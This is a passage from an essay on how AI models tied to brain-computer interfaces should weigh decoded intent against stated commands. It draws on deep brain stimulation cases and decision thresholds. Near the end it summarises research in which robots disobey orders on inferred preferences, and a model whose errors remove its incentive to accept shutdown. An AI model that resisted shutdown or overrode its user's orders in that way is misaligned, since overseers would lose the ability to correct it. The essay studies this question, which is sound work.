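A missing error response does not mean the user approves. The detector in the example misses one error in five, and Chavarriaga and colleagues note that responses tend to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it. When an agent handles a whole task, the user only monitors it, so the signal may be weakest when the user has delegated the most.

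The hardest case is a user who says "go on" but whose brain produces an error signal. What the assistant should do depends on which came first. If the user says "go on", then sees the final text of an email and the detector registers an error, he may have noticed something he didn't know about when he spoke, such as a wrong price, so the assistant should hold the email and ask. If he sees the text, produces the error response and then says "go on", he has already had a chance to consider whatever startled him, and the assistant should send the email.

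The probabilities support this, provided that "go on" is reliable. Suppose that 2% of the time he says it, he actually wants to stop. The error signal is eight times as likely when he wants to stop as when he doesn't (80% against 10%), so detecting it raises the probability that he wants to stop from 2% to only 14%. If "go on" came through a decoder that is wrong one time in ten, the same signal raises the probability from 10% to 47%. The assistant then has reason to doubt that he said "go on", and should check through another channel if he has one.

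Once the assistant has confirmed his answer, though, it should follow that answer over the error signal. If it held back the email, he would probably react to that as an error too, and more strongly if the finding about the robot carries over. An assistant that treated every error response as an order would then have to send the email. Even a rule that stop signals always take priority would therefore have to let him cancel this one by saying "go on".

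## When a brain implant acts on a state the patient has not reported

Some brain implants respond to activity that the patient can't observe, whereas an error response follows an event that the user has seen. These implants change the patient's treatment without waiting for a command. Patients already live with them, so their experience shows what can happen when a machine acts on a decoded state.

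### Stimulation that adjusts itself

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The pulses can relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease and the shaking of essential tremor, and researchers are testing them for depression and other psychiatric disorders. A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day at settings a clinician has chosen. In closed-loop stimulation, also known as adaptive or responsive DBS, the device adjusts the pulses by itself according to the brain activity it records.

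In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, BrainSense Adaptive from the device maker Medtronic. Medtronic (2025) called it the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever, which is fair if a BCI may control a device inside its user's own body. The system measures beta activity, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be strong when a patient's medication has worn off and he is stiff and slow. In one of its two modes, a simple rule turns beta power B into stimulation strength A:

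- if B is above an upper threshold, raise A
- if B is below a lower threshold, reduce A
- if B is between the two, leave A as it is

The clinician sets both thresholds and the minimum and maximum for A. The other mode has a single threshold and reacts faster, to bursts of beta activity that last more than about half a second. Neither mode uses what the patient says at the time.

Medtronic's ADAPT-PD trial began with 68 people who already used continuous stimulation, according to the review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. Thirty of them tried both adaptive modes in random order without knowing which was which, and 40 took part in an optional follow-up of about ten months. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes the main outcome as the share of patients who had about as many good hours as they'd had with continuous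 stimulation. Patients used a diary at home to record good hours, when they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. About nine in ten met this goal in the two-threshold mode and about four in five in the single-threshold mode.

Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) presents the trial as showing that adaptive stimulation is effective and that patients prefer it. The trial's main measure supports a more modest conclusion, that most people already using continuous stimulation do about as well with adaptive stimulation. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* also mentions clinically meaningful differences between the modes, but these come from unblinded comparisons, so the patients' expectations may have contributed. Earlier evidence is weaker. The review cites a pooled analysis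 of 19 studies, each with at most 14 participants, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement by about 34% and used about 55% less energy.

In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients rated themselves at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. As a group they felt better on adaptive stimulation, though only three improved significantly as individuals, and all eight knew which kind they were getting. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The device used the neural signal to adjust stimulation from minute to minute, but the patients' own reports were the basis for deciding whether it should keep doing so.

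### Tremor that starts its own treatment

Essential tremor mainly appears when people use their hands, so a stimulator could switch off when the hands are still. Engineers at the University of Washington tried this with a 58-year-old man who had a stimulating lead in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and a strip of electrodes over the part of the motor cortex that controls his right hand. Beta activity in that part of the cortex falls when a person moves. The system raised the stimulation from zero to 2.4 volts when beta activity fell below one threshold, and switched the stimulation off when beta activity rose above a second, higher threshold.

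The engineers had him bring his hand to his mouth and then rest it, ten times. Stimulation reached full strength during every movement and dropped to zero during every rest. The system took about three seconds to react, so he shook briefly at the start of each movement. He told interviewers that this wasn't a big deal and he had got used to it.

The signal indicated that the man was moving, and he said nothing about stimulation. The implant acted on the signal, which hardly conflicted with anything he wanted. He meant to lift his hand, and he had agreed beforehand that lifting it should start the treatment. His case is much like that of the sleeper who has asked for the light to go off.

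The engineers could also tolerate many false activations. A conventional stimulator runs the whole time a patient is at rest, so a detector that wrongly stimulates for 20% of that time still removes 80% of the unneeded stimulation. A later system that read signals only from the thalamus had a false-positive rate of about 20% and suppressed tremor by about 90%. The tremor patient's alternative was stimulation all day, whereas an assistant should do nothing without a command, so one that wrongly sent email at anything like this rate would be useless.

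A patient might also learn to control the stimulator on purpose, for example by imagining a movement when he wants more current. The brain signal, otherwise a by-product of moving, would then be closer to a command. Herron's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016) treated this deliberate control as future work, and the Washington group later explored it. *Controlling our brains* (Brown, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) describes an interview with a tremor patient who used the experimental system. It notes that some people with ordinary stimulators feel estranged or isolated, and leaves open whether neural control would ease such problems or make them worse. A patient who can turn up the current by thinking may feel less controlled by his device, but he also has one more thing to manage and may blame himself when his hand shakes.

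### A signal linked to craving

Unlike the tremor patient, who had no reason to resist his treatment, people who binge may want to eat just when the device acts to stop them. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) describes the treatment of two women, aged 45 and 56, who had binge eating disorder and severe obesity despite gastric bypass surgery. Both had episodes in which they felt unable to stop eating. The researchers placed electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and recorded from them for six months before starting treatment.

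In the laboratory, a psychiatrist lowered each woman's mood and then offered her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favorite foods. In the two seconds before a bite, slow brain activity (2 to 8 cycles a second) rose by 2.4 decibels in one woman and 5.6 in the other. Before bites of an ordinary meal, it rose by 0.6 and 0.3. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the implant to save a recording when they had a craving and were about to eat. Slow activity was again stronger before these episodes than when the women were calm or merely hungry, although in the second woman it was stronger only on the left side.

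The signal was much less specific than this suggests. Among the moments the device had flagged, slow activity was raised in 74% of those from the first woman's reported episodes and 63% of those from her ordinary waking hours. For the second woman, the figures were 77% and 46%. Shivacharan and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but a standard test on the published counts for the first woman gives a probability of about 8% that a difference this large would arise by chance, so her result is weaker than it looks.

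During treatment, the device stimulated each woman about 400 times a day for ten seconds at a time, or about 2,800 times a week. Before treatment, the women had reported roughly four or five episodes a week, so few of the stimulations can have come just before a binge. The researchers capped the number at 700 a day and switched the treatment off at night because slow activity also rises during sleep.

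After six months, the women reported 80% and 87% fewer episodes and had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms. Both felt more in control of their eating, and the second woman no longer met the criteria for the disorder. Another report from this line of research, *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity*, describes a participant who felt more in control within a day of starting, and whose weekly episodes fell from 12 to five over 12 weeks. The results are encouraging, but there was no untreated group for comparison, and the women knew for most of the period that they were receiving stimulation. It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the decoding, since 400 stimulations a day might help regardless of what triggered them.

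When the device detected a craving, it delivered stimulation, even though the woman may have wanted to eat. It was acting on her longer-standing wish to stop bingeing, for which she had accepted brain surgery. She had stated that wish but had not reported the craving, so in this case the decoded state was evidence about when to apply a standing instruction, a direction given in advance about how the device should treat later signals.

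### A warning before a relapse

A patient with depression may say he is well while his brain activity suggests otherwise. Doctors normally follow depression through interviews and questionnaires, whose scores also rise when a patient is having a bad week. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) looked for a more stable marker in ten people whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. After 24 weeks of stimulation, nine had improved substantially and seven were in remission. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish brain recordings made early in treatment, when the patients were ill, from those made after they had recovered.

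One participant did well for several months and then relapsed. When the researchers later ran the classifier on this person's recordings, it showed a change about a month before clinical assessments made the relapse clear. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes further cases presented by Christopher Rozell, one of the study's leaders. In some, the marker changed well before the clinical scores did. In others, passing anxiety raised the scores of patients who were still responding to treatment, and the marker could have helped doctors avoid an unnecessary adjustment.

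In the relapse, the patient's reports and interviews prevailed, because nobody was acting on the marker at the time. These cases therefore can't show whether earlier treatment would have prevented the relapse. Nor do they show how often the marker would raise a false alarm. Suppose that one month in 20 leads up to a relapse, that the marker catches 80% of these months, and that it also raises an alarm in 10% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

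0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

That is a good reason to phone the patient but not to overrule him. He might be right that he feels fine, since the marker concerns what may happen next month. If he asked an assistant to accept an offer on his house during that time, the alarm would be very weak evidence about whether he meant it.

### Asking the patient with the stimulator off

Stimulation can also change the person who has to decide about it. The Dutch case report *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received his stimulator, it made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but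 he moved so poorly that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting in between that gave him both sound judgement and adequate movement.

The patient could leave the stimulation off and live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or have it on and live in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and largely look after himself. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose to have it on and, as he had wished, entered the chronic ward of a psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment order.

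The doctors relied on the idea of capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information, apply it to one's own situation, weigh the options and express a choice. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. The man had it with the stimulator off but not with it on, so the answer he gave with it off counted. He might well have given the same answer while manic, but his choice had authority because he had capacity when he made it. No measurement of how strongly he wanted to move could have given it that authority.

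His clear state wasn't neutral either, because he was bedridden when he answered and the prospect of remaining so must have weighed heavily. But a choice between bad options can still be competent, and he knew from experience what both were like. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer read the case in 2013 as a conflict between autonomy and authenticity, in which a patient can feel more himself in the condition that deprives him of self-control. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* disputes her reading. The two values conflict less if one considers when he chose, since he was still autonomous when he decided to give up much of his autonomy.

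The review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders after this treatment in patients with Parkinson's disease, along with depression, psychosis and anxiety. It also mentions studies in which patients controlled their impulses better afterwards, so stimulation alone doesn't show that a patient's judgement is worse. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* that capacity may also be in doubt before surgery, because most of the disorders treated this way can affect memory, attention and planning.

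### A request for more

The Dutch patient's doctors followed his wish, but the neurologist Matthis Synofzik in Tübingen refused a patient's request, as Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts. The patient, a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. After a battery change, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

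| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which the patient felt roughly normal. The next day he felt fine but asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent elation might be unhealthy and that good events should still be able to lift a person's mood. The patient eventually gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

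No decoder was involved in this case. The patient stated his wish clearly, and the clinician refused it. Synofzik and his co-authors later argued that doctors needn't exceed established therapeutic levels at a patient's request, any more than they let patients calibrate a pacemaker. An objection in Nautilus is that people know little about regulating a heartbeat but a lot about their own mood. This has some force, especially since the man asked at 3 volts, when he was calm, and not at 4 volts, when he was elated. It would be hard to say that he lacked capacity. A better defence of the refusal is that a patient's right to decline treatment doesn't give him a right to any treatment he asks for, particularly when nobody knows its long-term effects.

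An older case shows what can happen when a device obeys every request. A 1986 paper in *Pain* described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a control that let her adjust the current. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years, she neglected her family and her hygiene, had repeated heart rhythm disturbances and developed an open sore on the finger she used. She got help only after her family put pressure on her. Each press was a clear stated command, but it also made her want to press again, so the number of presses was poor evidence of how she wanted to live.

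In these cases the clinician shares authority with the patient, though their powers are unequal. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, hold that a doctor must follow a competent patient's will even against the doctor's own advice, including when problems arise during treatment. They also note that a patient can stop taking a pill whenever he likes, but largely depends on a doctor to change the settings of a stimulator. A patient whose device acts on his mood therefore has little recourse if the doctor doesn't listen. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, argued that the mental health law of England and Wales, as it then stood, could allow deep brain stimulation for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent, and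 they called for specific safeguards.

### Binding oneself in advance

People who expect their wishes to change can try to limit what they may do later. In the classic example, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore his orders to untie him. Some people with bipolar disorder write similar instructions, asking for treatment during their next manic episode even if they refuse it then. Dutch law has allowed such self-binding directives since 2008.

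The man selling his house could also do this by telling his assistant, "Send nothing about the house until my wife has read it, whatever I say just after the stimulator goes up." If he later tries to say "send it", the assistant has two conflicting instructions from him. The assistant would normally follow the later one, but he gave the earlier one to prevent that.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's earlier wishes should override his present interests. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that people have a lasting interest in shaping their lives as a whole, so a decision someone makes while competent should bind his carers after he loses capacity. Rebecca Dresser replied that the person now living with the decision has his own interests, which may have changed in ways he didn't foresee. Her objection is strongest when the earlier state is gone for good, as in dementia,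 and weaker when it can return, because someone can then ask the person again. The Dutch patient's doctors could in principle turn the stimulator down after a year and ask whether he still preferred the ward.

The instruction doesn't bind him if he can revoke it at any moment, but making it irrevocable may trap him with one badly worded sentence. He could instead make any change take effect only after a day, which is long enough for a burst of boldness to pass, but he might lose the buyer. He could require his wife's agreement, which gives her a veto he may come to regret. Or he could allow changes only when the stimulator has been at its usual setting for some hours. This is easy to check, but a usual setting doesn't guarantee that he has capacity, and his may itself be too high.

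The instruction should also name an observable trigger, such as "if the stimulator has raised its output in the past hour". "If I'm not myself" leaves the judgement to the assistant, and the improved mood that a depression treatment is meant to produce could look to an outsider like not being himself. The instruction should also state clearly what the assistant may do. Waiting or asking again does limited harm if the trigger is wrong, but acting against his spoken refusal could do a great deal of harm.

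The two women with binge eating disorder bound themselves differently from Odysseus. He heard the song, wanted to follow it and struggled against the ropes, so his sailors could see the conflict. The women's device tries to keep the craving from taking hold. If it succeeds, a woman has no reason to protest. This is kinder than overruling her, but it also means no one can learn from a protest that she has changed her mind. Her only real chance to revoke the arrangement comes when she talks to her doctors between stimulations, and by then months of treatment may have influenced what she wants. That she feels more in control counts in the treatment's favor, but a feeling of control is weak evidence about what caused an action.

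### What patients want from the device

Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about closed-loop devices. Their four main concerns were control over how the device works, being their authentic selves, effects on relationships, and meaningful consent. A device that reads beta activity or mood markers does not directly address any of these concerns.

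Patients who want control over their lives don't necessarily want control over their implant's settings. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery to several months afterwards. Over that time, the patients came to feel more in control of their lives and to want less control over the stimulator. They apparently cared more about being able to walk or cook than about choosing a voltage. People with psychiatric implants may feel differently, since the stimulation changes their mood as well as what they can do.

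Sara Goering and colleagues argued in *Staying in the Loop* (2017) that control by a device needn't reduce a person's agency. Their account is relational, meaning that people are never agents entirely alone. A friend who notices that someone is getting irritable and suggests a walk helps them act as the person they want to be. A closed-loop stimulator could help in a similar way, provided the patient stays involved in how it works. The account explains why the women with the eating disorder could feel more self-controlled with a device that acted without their input.

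A critic can reply that the friend offers a suggestion, which the irritable man can question or reject, while the stimulator changes his mood directly. The man can also see what his friend is doing. Defenders might answer that friends often influence people without giving reasons, for instance by being calm themselves. That's true, but a man can usually notice that his friend's company affects him and go home, whereas a patient may not notice a ten-second stimulation and can't walk away from it. Relationships can also be domineering, so calling a device part of a relationship doesn't show that the relationship is good. The comparison with a friend probably suits an AI assistant better than a stimulator, because an assistant can say what it has noticed and wait for an answer.

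### Where an assistant differs

A stimulator changes the brain activity it measures. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that in the first human trials of adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the device responded to long bursts of beta activity and shortened them. A drop in beta activity might then mean that the patient's medication is working, or only that the stimulator is on. The tremor patient's system treated low beta activity as a sign of movement, but stimulation also lowered his beta activity at rest, so the stimulator could have stayed on when he wasn't moving. This was a main reason the engineers used separate thresholds for switching stimulation on and off.

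An assistant that sends email can influence its user through the drafts and suggestions it shows him, but he can read those and disagree, and the assistant doesn't directly change his motor cortex. If he also has a stimulator, the assistant may be able to learn that the stimulator's output has changed. It couldn't turn the device down and ask him again, as the Dutch doctors did, and letting it try would be dangerous.

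An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease can also do much less than an assistant can. It raises or lowers one quantity, and a wrong adjustment usually wears off soon after the device corrects it. The tremor patient's system could go from zero to full strength, or back, in 1.2 seconds. An assistant can write to anyone, in any words, and some of what it does is permanent. Patients who agree to closed-loop stimulation can therefore know fairly well what they are agreeing to, because it is more or less of a treatment they have already tried. Nobody could give equally informed consent to an assistant acting on whatever their brain activity suggests they want.

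Finally, a clinician tests the stimulator's range before the device may use it. The Washington engineers raised the tremor patient's stimulation at increasing speeds until the tingling surprised him, then chose a slower speed. An assistant's user has no clinician to test how much he can tolerate. He could set limits himself, for example on whom the assistant may write to without asking, but he would have to foresee when he would want them.

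## Which signal should govern in a conflict

No user can foresee every conflict, so an assistant also needs a rule for those he hasn't provided for. There are six main candidates:

- The stated command always wins.
- Decoded intent wins when the decoder is confident enough.
- The assistant weighs the two signals by their reliability.
- The decoded signal only proposes an action, and the user decides.
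- Any stop signal wins.
- The user's standing instruction decides.

### Letting one signal win

If the stated command always takes priority, the assistant in the house example obeys the command the man gave with his gaze and waits. This rule takes one sentence to explain to him, and he can think about accepting the offer without the assistant acting on the thought. The rule also lets him correct the decoder, which he couldn't do if the decoder could overrule him.

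The rule works badly for people whose gaze is less reliable than their decoder. It can help a user with complete locked-in syndrome only if some agreed brain signal counts as a stated command.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose a related rule, that AI systems that interpret brain activity should owe their users the fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as a doctor or lawyer does. A second AI, the guardian model, would check each proposed action against these duties and block any that breached them. To make a robotic arm more responsive, the system could use brain activity that precedes a conscious intention, but it could not start a movement on that activity alone. If its predictions stopped matching what the user consciously did, it would recalibrate and give priority to conscious control signals.

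Under this proposal, Nancy Smith's piano would not have played until she tried to play it. The proposal doesn't settle the house example, because the man may have been equally conscious of attempting "send it" and of looking at "wait". A duty to protect his interests could also conflict with deference to him, for instance if the guardian model classified the sale as a mistake and blocked an email he had confirmed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define users' best interests without constraining their autonomy, and suggest designs that let users overrule the AI.

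The opposite rule, that decoded intent takes priority when the decoder's confidence is high, would help a user whose eyes are failing. But high confidence about the user's words doesn't show whom they were meant for. The decoder's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how often it is right when another good signal contradicts it.

### Weighing the two signals

Suppose that the decoder picks correctly between "send" and "wait" 92% of the time and the eye tracker 97% of the time, whichever the man means. Suppose also that both wishes are equally likely beforehand and that the two devices err independently. The decoder can then output "send" while his gaze selects "wait" in two ways:

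he means "send" and the gaze selection is wrong: 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.0276

he means "wait" and the decoder is wrong: 0.08 × 0.97 = 0.0776

The probability that he means "send" is therefore

0.0276 / (0.0276 + 0.0776) ≈ 26%

A decoder that is right 92% of the time overall is right in only about a quarter of these conflicts. To be right in 95% of them, it would need an overall accuracy of about 99.8%. Weighing the two signals has the advantage of adapting to the user. If illness had reduced the accuracy of his gaze selections to 80%, "send" would have a 74% chance of being what he intended, and always following the stated command would be wrong in about three in four such conflicts.

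The result also depends on what the assistant expects. If the man said this morning that he would probably accept, and the assistant takes this as odds of 3 to 1 for "send", the probability rises from 26% to 52%. But the decoder's language model may already have used the remark to select words, and the assistant would then be counting it twice.

The calculation does not hold when the two signals share faults. Suppose the second signal is a cursor click decoded from the same implant, still 97% accurate, and that both signals are wrong together 2% of the time instead of the 0.24% expected from independent errors. Then only the decoder is wrong 6% of the time, and only the click is wrong 1% of the time, so when they conflict, "send" has a one-in-seven chance of being correct. If every wrong click coincides with a decoder error, "send" is never correct in a conflict.

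Faults that affect both signals do more harm when the signals agree, because the assistant then sees no conflict. If errors are independent, two signals that both indicate "send" are wrong about once in 370. If every wrong click coincides with a decoder error, they are wrong about once in 32.

A shared cause can also make both signals less accurate for a while. If tiredness reduces the decoder's accuracy to 75% and the accuracy of the man's gaze to 70%, "send" has a 56% chance of being correct and becomes the assistant's best guess. The assistant therefore needs estimates of each signal's accuracy for this user in his present condition, which a test done when he was rested won't provide.

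Even perfect figures don't help if he changed his mind, because both signals may then be accurate.

### When to act and when to ask

A 26% chance is far too low to justify sending an email, which can't be undone, and even 74% would be too low. Under the fourth rule, the assistant proposes the action and lets the user decide. *When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) applies this idea to cleaning robots for people with motor impairments. A user who notices crumbs on the floor may not want a robot to clean while he has guests.

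In their design, one classifier uses EEG to estimate the probability p_r that the user regards a mess as needing attention. If p_r is above a threshold α, the robot gives a soft chime or a light. A second classifier then estimates from his reaction the probability p_c that he approves. The robot cleans only if

p_r > α and p_c > β

where β is a second threshold. A veto, hesitation or lack of response all mean that it does nothing. Nguyen and Mayer plan to test the idea first with an experimenter secretly controlling the robot. Participants will see the same mess in different social situations and say afterwards whether they wanted the robot to act.

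The design separates noticing a possible intent from getting permission to act on it, which is what the man needs when he is only thinking about the offer. But both classifiers use the same EEG, so a disturbance that triggers the proposal could also produce the approval. Nguyen and Mayer also concede that doing nothing when in doubt may delay useful help.

In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a user with severe motor impairments forms a general goal and answers the agent's clarifying questions with a neural "yes" or "no". They discuss the objection that this turns users into supervisors who must keep checking for errors through a very slow channel. They answer that the agent should communicate its confidence and ask when the input is ambiguous.

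They also propose measuring how often users explicitly disagree with the agent, and treat a high rate as a sign that users are paying attention. It could equally mean that the agent is often wrong.

How ambiguous the input must be before the agent asks depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the user meant the order, L the cost of acting if he didn't, and c the cost of asking, including his effort and the delay. If a question always brings out what he wants, the expected costs are

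acting without asking: (1 − p)L

asking first: c

Acting is better when (1 − p)L is less than c, which means

p > 1 − c/L

Suppose that answering a question takes the user five seconds. If the assistant opens YouTube by mistake, closing it takes him ten seconds, so the assistant should act without asking whenever p, the probability that it has his intent right, is above 50%. If it makes a wrong payment, he might need five hours (18,000 seconds) of calls to get the money back, which raises the threshold to 99.97%. A decoder that is right 92% of the time is therefore accurate enough for opening YouTube but far from accurate enough for making payments.

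Questions are a greater burden on a user who needs 30 seconds to answer. The assistant should never ask him before opening YouTube, because answering would inconvenience him more than the mistake would. It should still ask before making a payment unless p is above 99.83%.

The assistant can also ignore a signal. Let p be the chance that the signal is a real order, M the user's loss if the assistant misses a real order, and c the user's loss from being asked a question. Ignoring the signal loses pM on average, which is less than the loss from asking when p is below c/M. For example, if a missed order takes a minute of the user's time and a question takes five seconds, the assistant should ignore signals with less than about an 8% chance of being an order. This would spare the user many questions about stray brain activity.

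The formula assumes that his answer is always right. Suppose the answer channel is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other signals. If the assistant asks whether to send the email and gets a "yes", the probability that he wants it sent rises from 26% to 87%, which is still too low. For a payment that starts at 92%, one "yes" raises the probability to 99.5%, still below the threshold. A second "yes" brings it just above the threshold if the two answers err independently, but adds little if they share a fault.

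The user may also stop reading the questions if there are too many, so a high threshold is safe only if he still considers each one.

### Obeying orders or inferring wishes

The threshold concerns whether the user gave an order, but an assistant might also doubt whether the order is good for the user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the trade-off between following orders and acting on inferred preferences.

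In one model, a person knows what he values, but the robot has to learn it from his orders. The value of an action is θᵀφ, where φ lists the action's features and θ gives how much the person cares about each. He picks an order with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how erratic he is. When β is near zero, he almost always gives the best order, and when β is very high, he orders almost at random. The robot estimates θ and takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if he ordered something else.

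If the robot's model is correct, the optimal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders, but only because it sometimes disobeys him. As it learns, it comes to follow his orders only when they are the best option.

This advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient. In the house example, an assistant that knew about the price and the deadline, but not about the man's promise to show his wife the email, would treat "wait" as a mistake.

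Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first several orders, say ten, and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

The robot in this model always knows what the order was, but an assistant connected to a BCI doesn't. If the assistant ignored the possibility of decoding errors, a bad decoder would make its user look erratic, and in this model a robot eventually gains more by disobeying an erratic person. The assistant should therefore keep its doubt about what the user ordered separate from doubt about whether the order is wise. The first is a reason to ask him, and the second may be a reason to warn him, though he still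 makes the decisions about his own house.

Ryan Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) with examples in which errors in a robot's model of human values remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduced a benchmark for robots that refuse orders.

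### Whether any stop signal should win

Carey's argument suggests that an assistant should handle stop signals separately from the estimate of what the user wants. The fifth rule goes further and gives any stop signal priority, whichever channel it comes through. In the house example, it leads to the same result as following the stated command. The two rules differ if the decoder outputs "wait" while his gaze selects "send", because the assistant would hold the email only under the fifth rule.

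The case for the stop rule is that holding an email usually delays it by a few minutes, while sending it wrongly may mean losing a house. But if an agent's task has 20 steps and each has a 3% chance of a false stop, 46% of tasks will halt at least once. If error-related potentials also count as stops, raising the false-stop rate to 10% per step, 88% of tasks will halt. The rule is therefore practical only for deliberate stop signals, and only if the user can easily resume.

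Urgent calls for help are an exception. Suppose the decoder outputs "call my carer" while the man's gaze selects "stop", with the same accuracies as before. The chance that he wants the call is again 26%. If failing to call when he needs help is 1,000 times as bad as disturbing the carer for nothing, the call is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. The assistant should therefore call, tell the carer that the signals conflicted, and let the carer check on him.

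This exception would be dangerous if the assistant could decide for itself what counts as an emergency, so the user should define that in advance. The user may also weigh the drawbacks differently, as the woman with the night-time brain switch did.

Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. A wheelchair should not stop halfway across a road, and a robotic arm should not freeze while holding hot tea over the user's lap. An assistant that has canceled a user's insurance policy but not yet bought the replacement would leave him uninsured if it stopped. In such cases, "stop" should mean taking the shortest route to a safe state and then waiting. Before it starts, the assistant should tell the user which steps it can't safely interrupt, so that he approves them as a unit. Otherwise it could use "safe state" as an excuse to finish what it was doing.

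### What the user can settle in advance

Users can give standing instructions to settle what the other rules leave open. The man could tell his assistant to ask before any payment, never to ask before opening a web page, and to treat a decoded "stop" as a pause. This is worthwhile because users' preferences differ. Silva's two participants, for example, preferred different settings for how strict their speech detector should be.

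The instruction may also fail to cover a conflict, or be out of date or badly worded when one arises. If an unconfirmed decoded phrase can change the instruction, a single false activation could remove the user's protection against all later ones. Changing the instruction should therefore require at least as much certainty as the riskiest action it permits.

### What developers and UNESCO already require

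AI companies already publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow, though they wrote them mainly for ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model should prioritize the higher level when instructions conflict. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI has since published a newer version, so details may have changed.

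Authority levels don't help in the house example, because both signals come from the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explains that when instructions are at the same level, the model should put explicit ones before implicit ones, and then later ones before earlier ones. "Wait" would win if a gaze selection counted as more explicit than a decoded phrase. If both were equally explicit, the later one would win, but the assistant may know only which signal arrived later, not which the user produced later.

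Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from "conversational inputs" such as documents and the results of software tools. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands. A decoded phrase could count as either a principal's command or a conversational input, depending on how the developer supplies it. If the developer puts it where typed messages normally go, Claude would presumably treat it as a command from the user. If it arrives as a tool result with a probability attached, it would be evidence of what the user wants.

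Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. This counts against letting decoded intent override a clear stated command. Its statement that stopping is rarely harmful is about requests from Anthropic to pause Claude, not a user's call for help. The online edition adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so an assistant built for implants might need its own rules.

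UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation's principle of freedom of thought as ensuring that people keep control over their mind and body. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent must be free and informed. The Recommendation also calls for restrictions on using neural data to nudge people.

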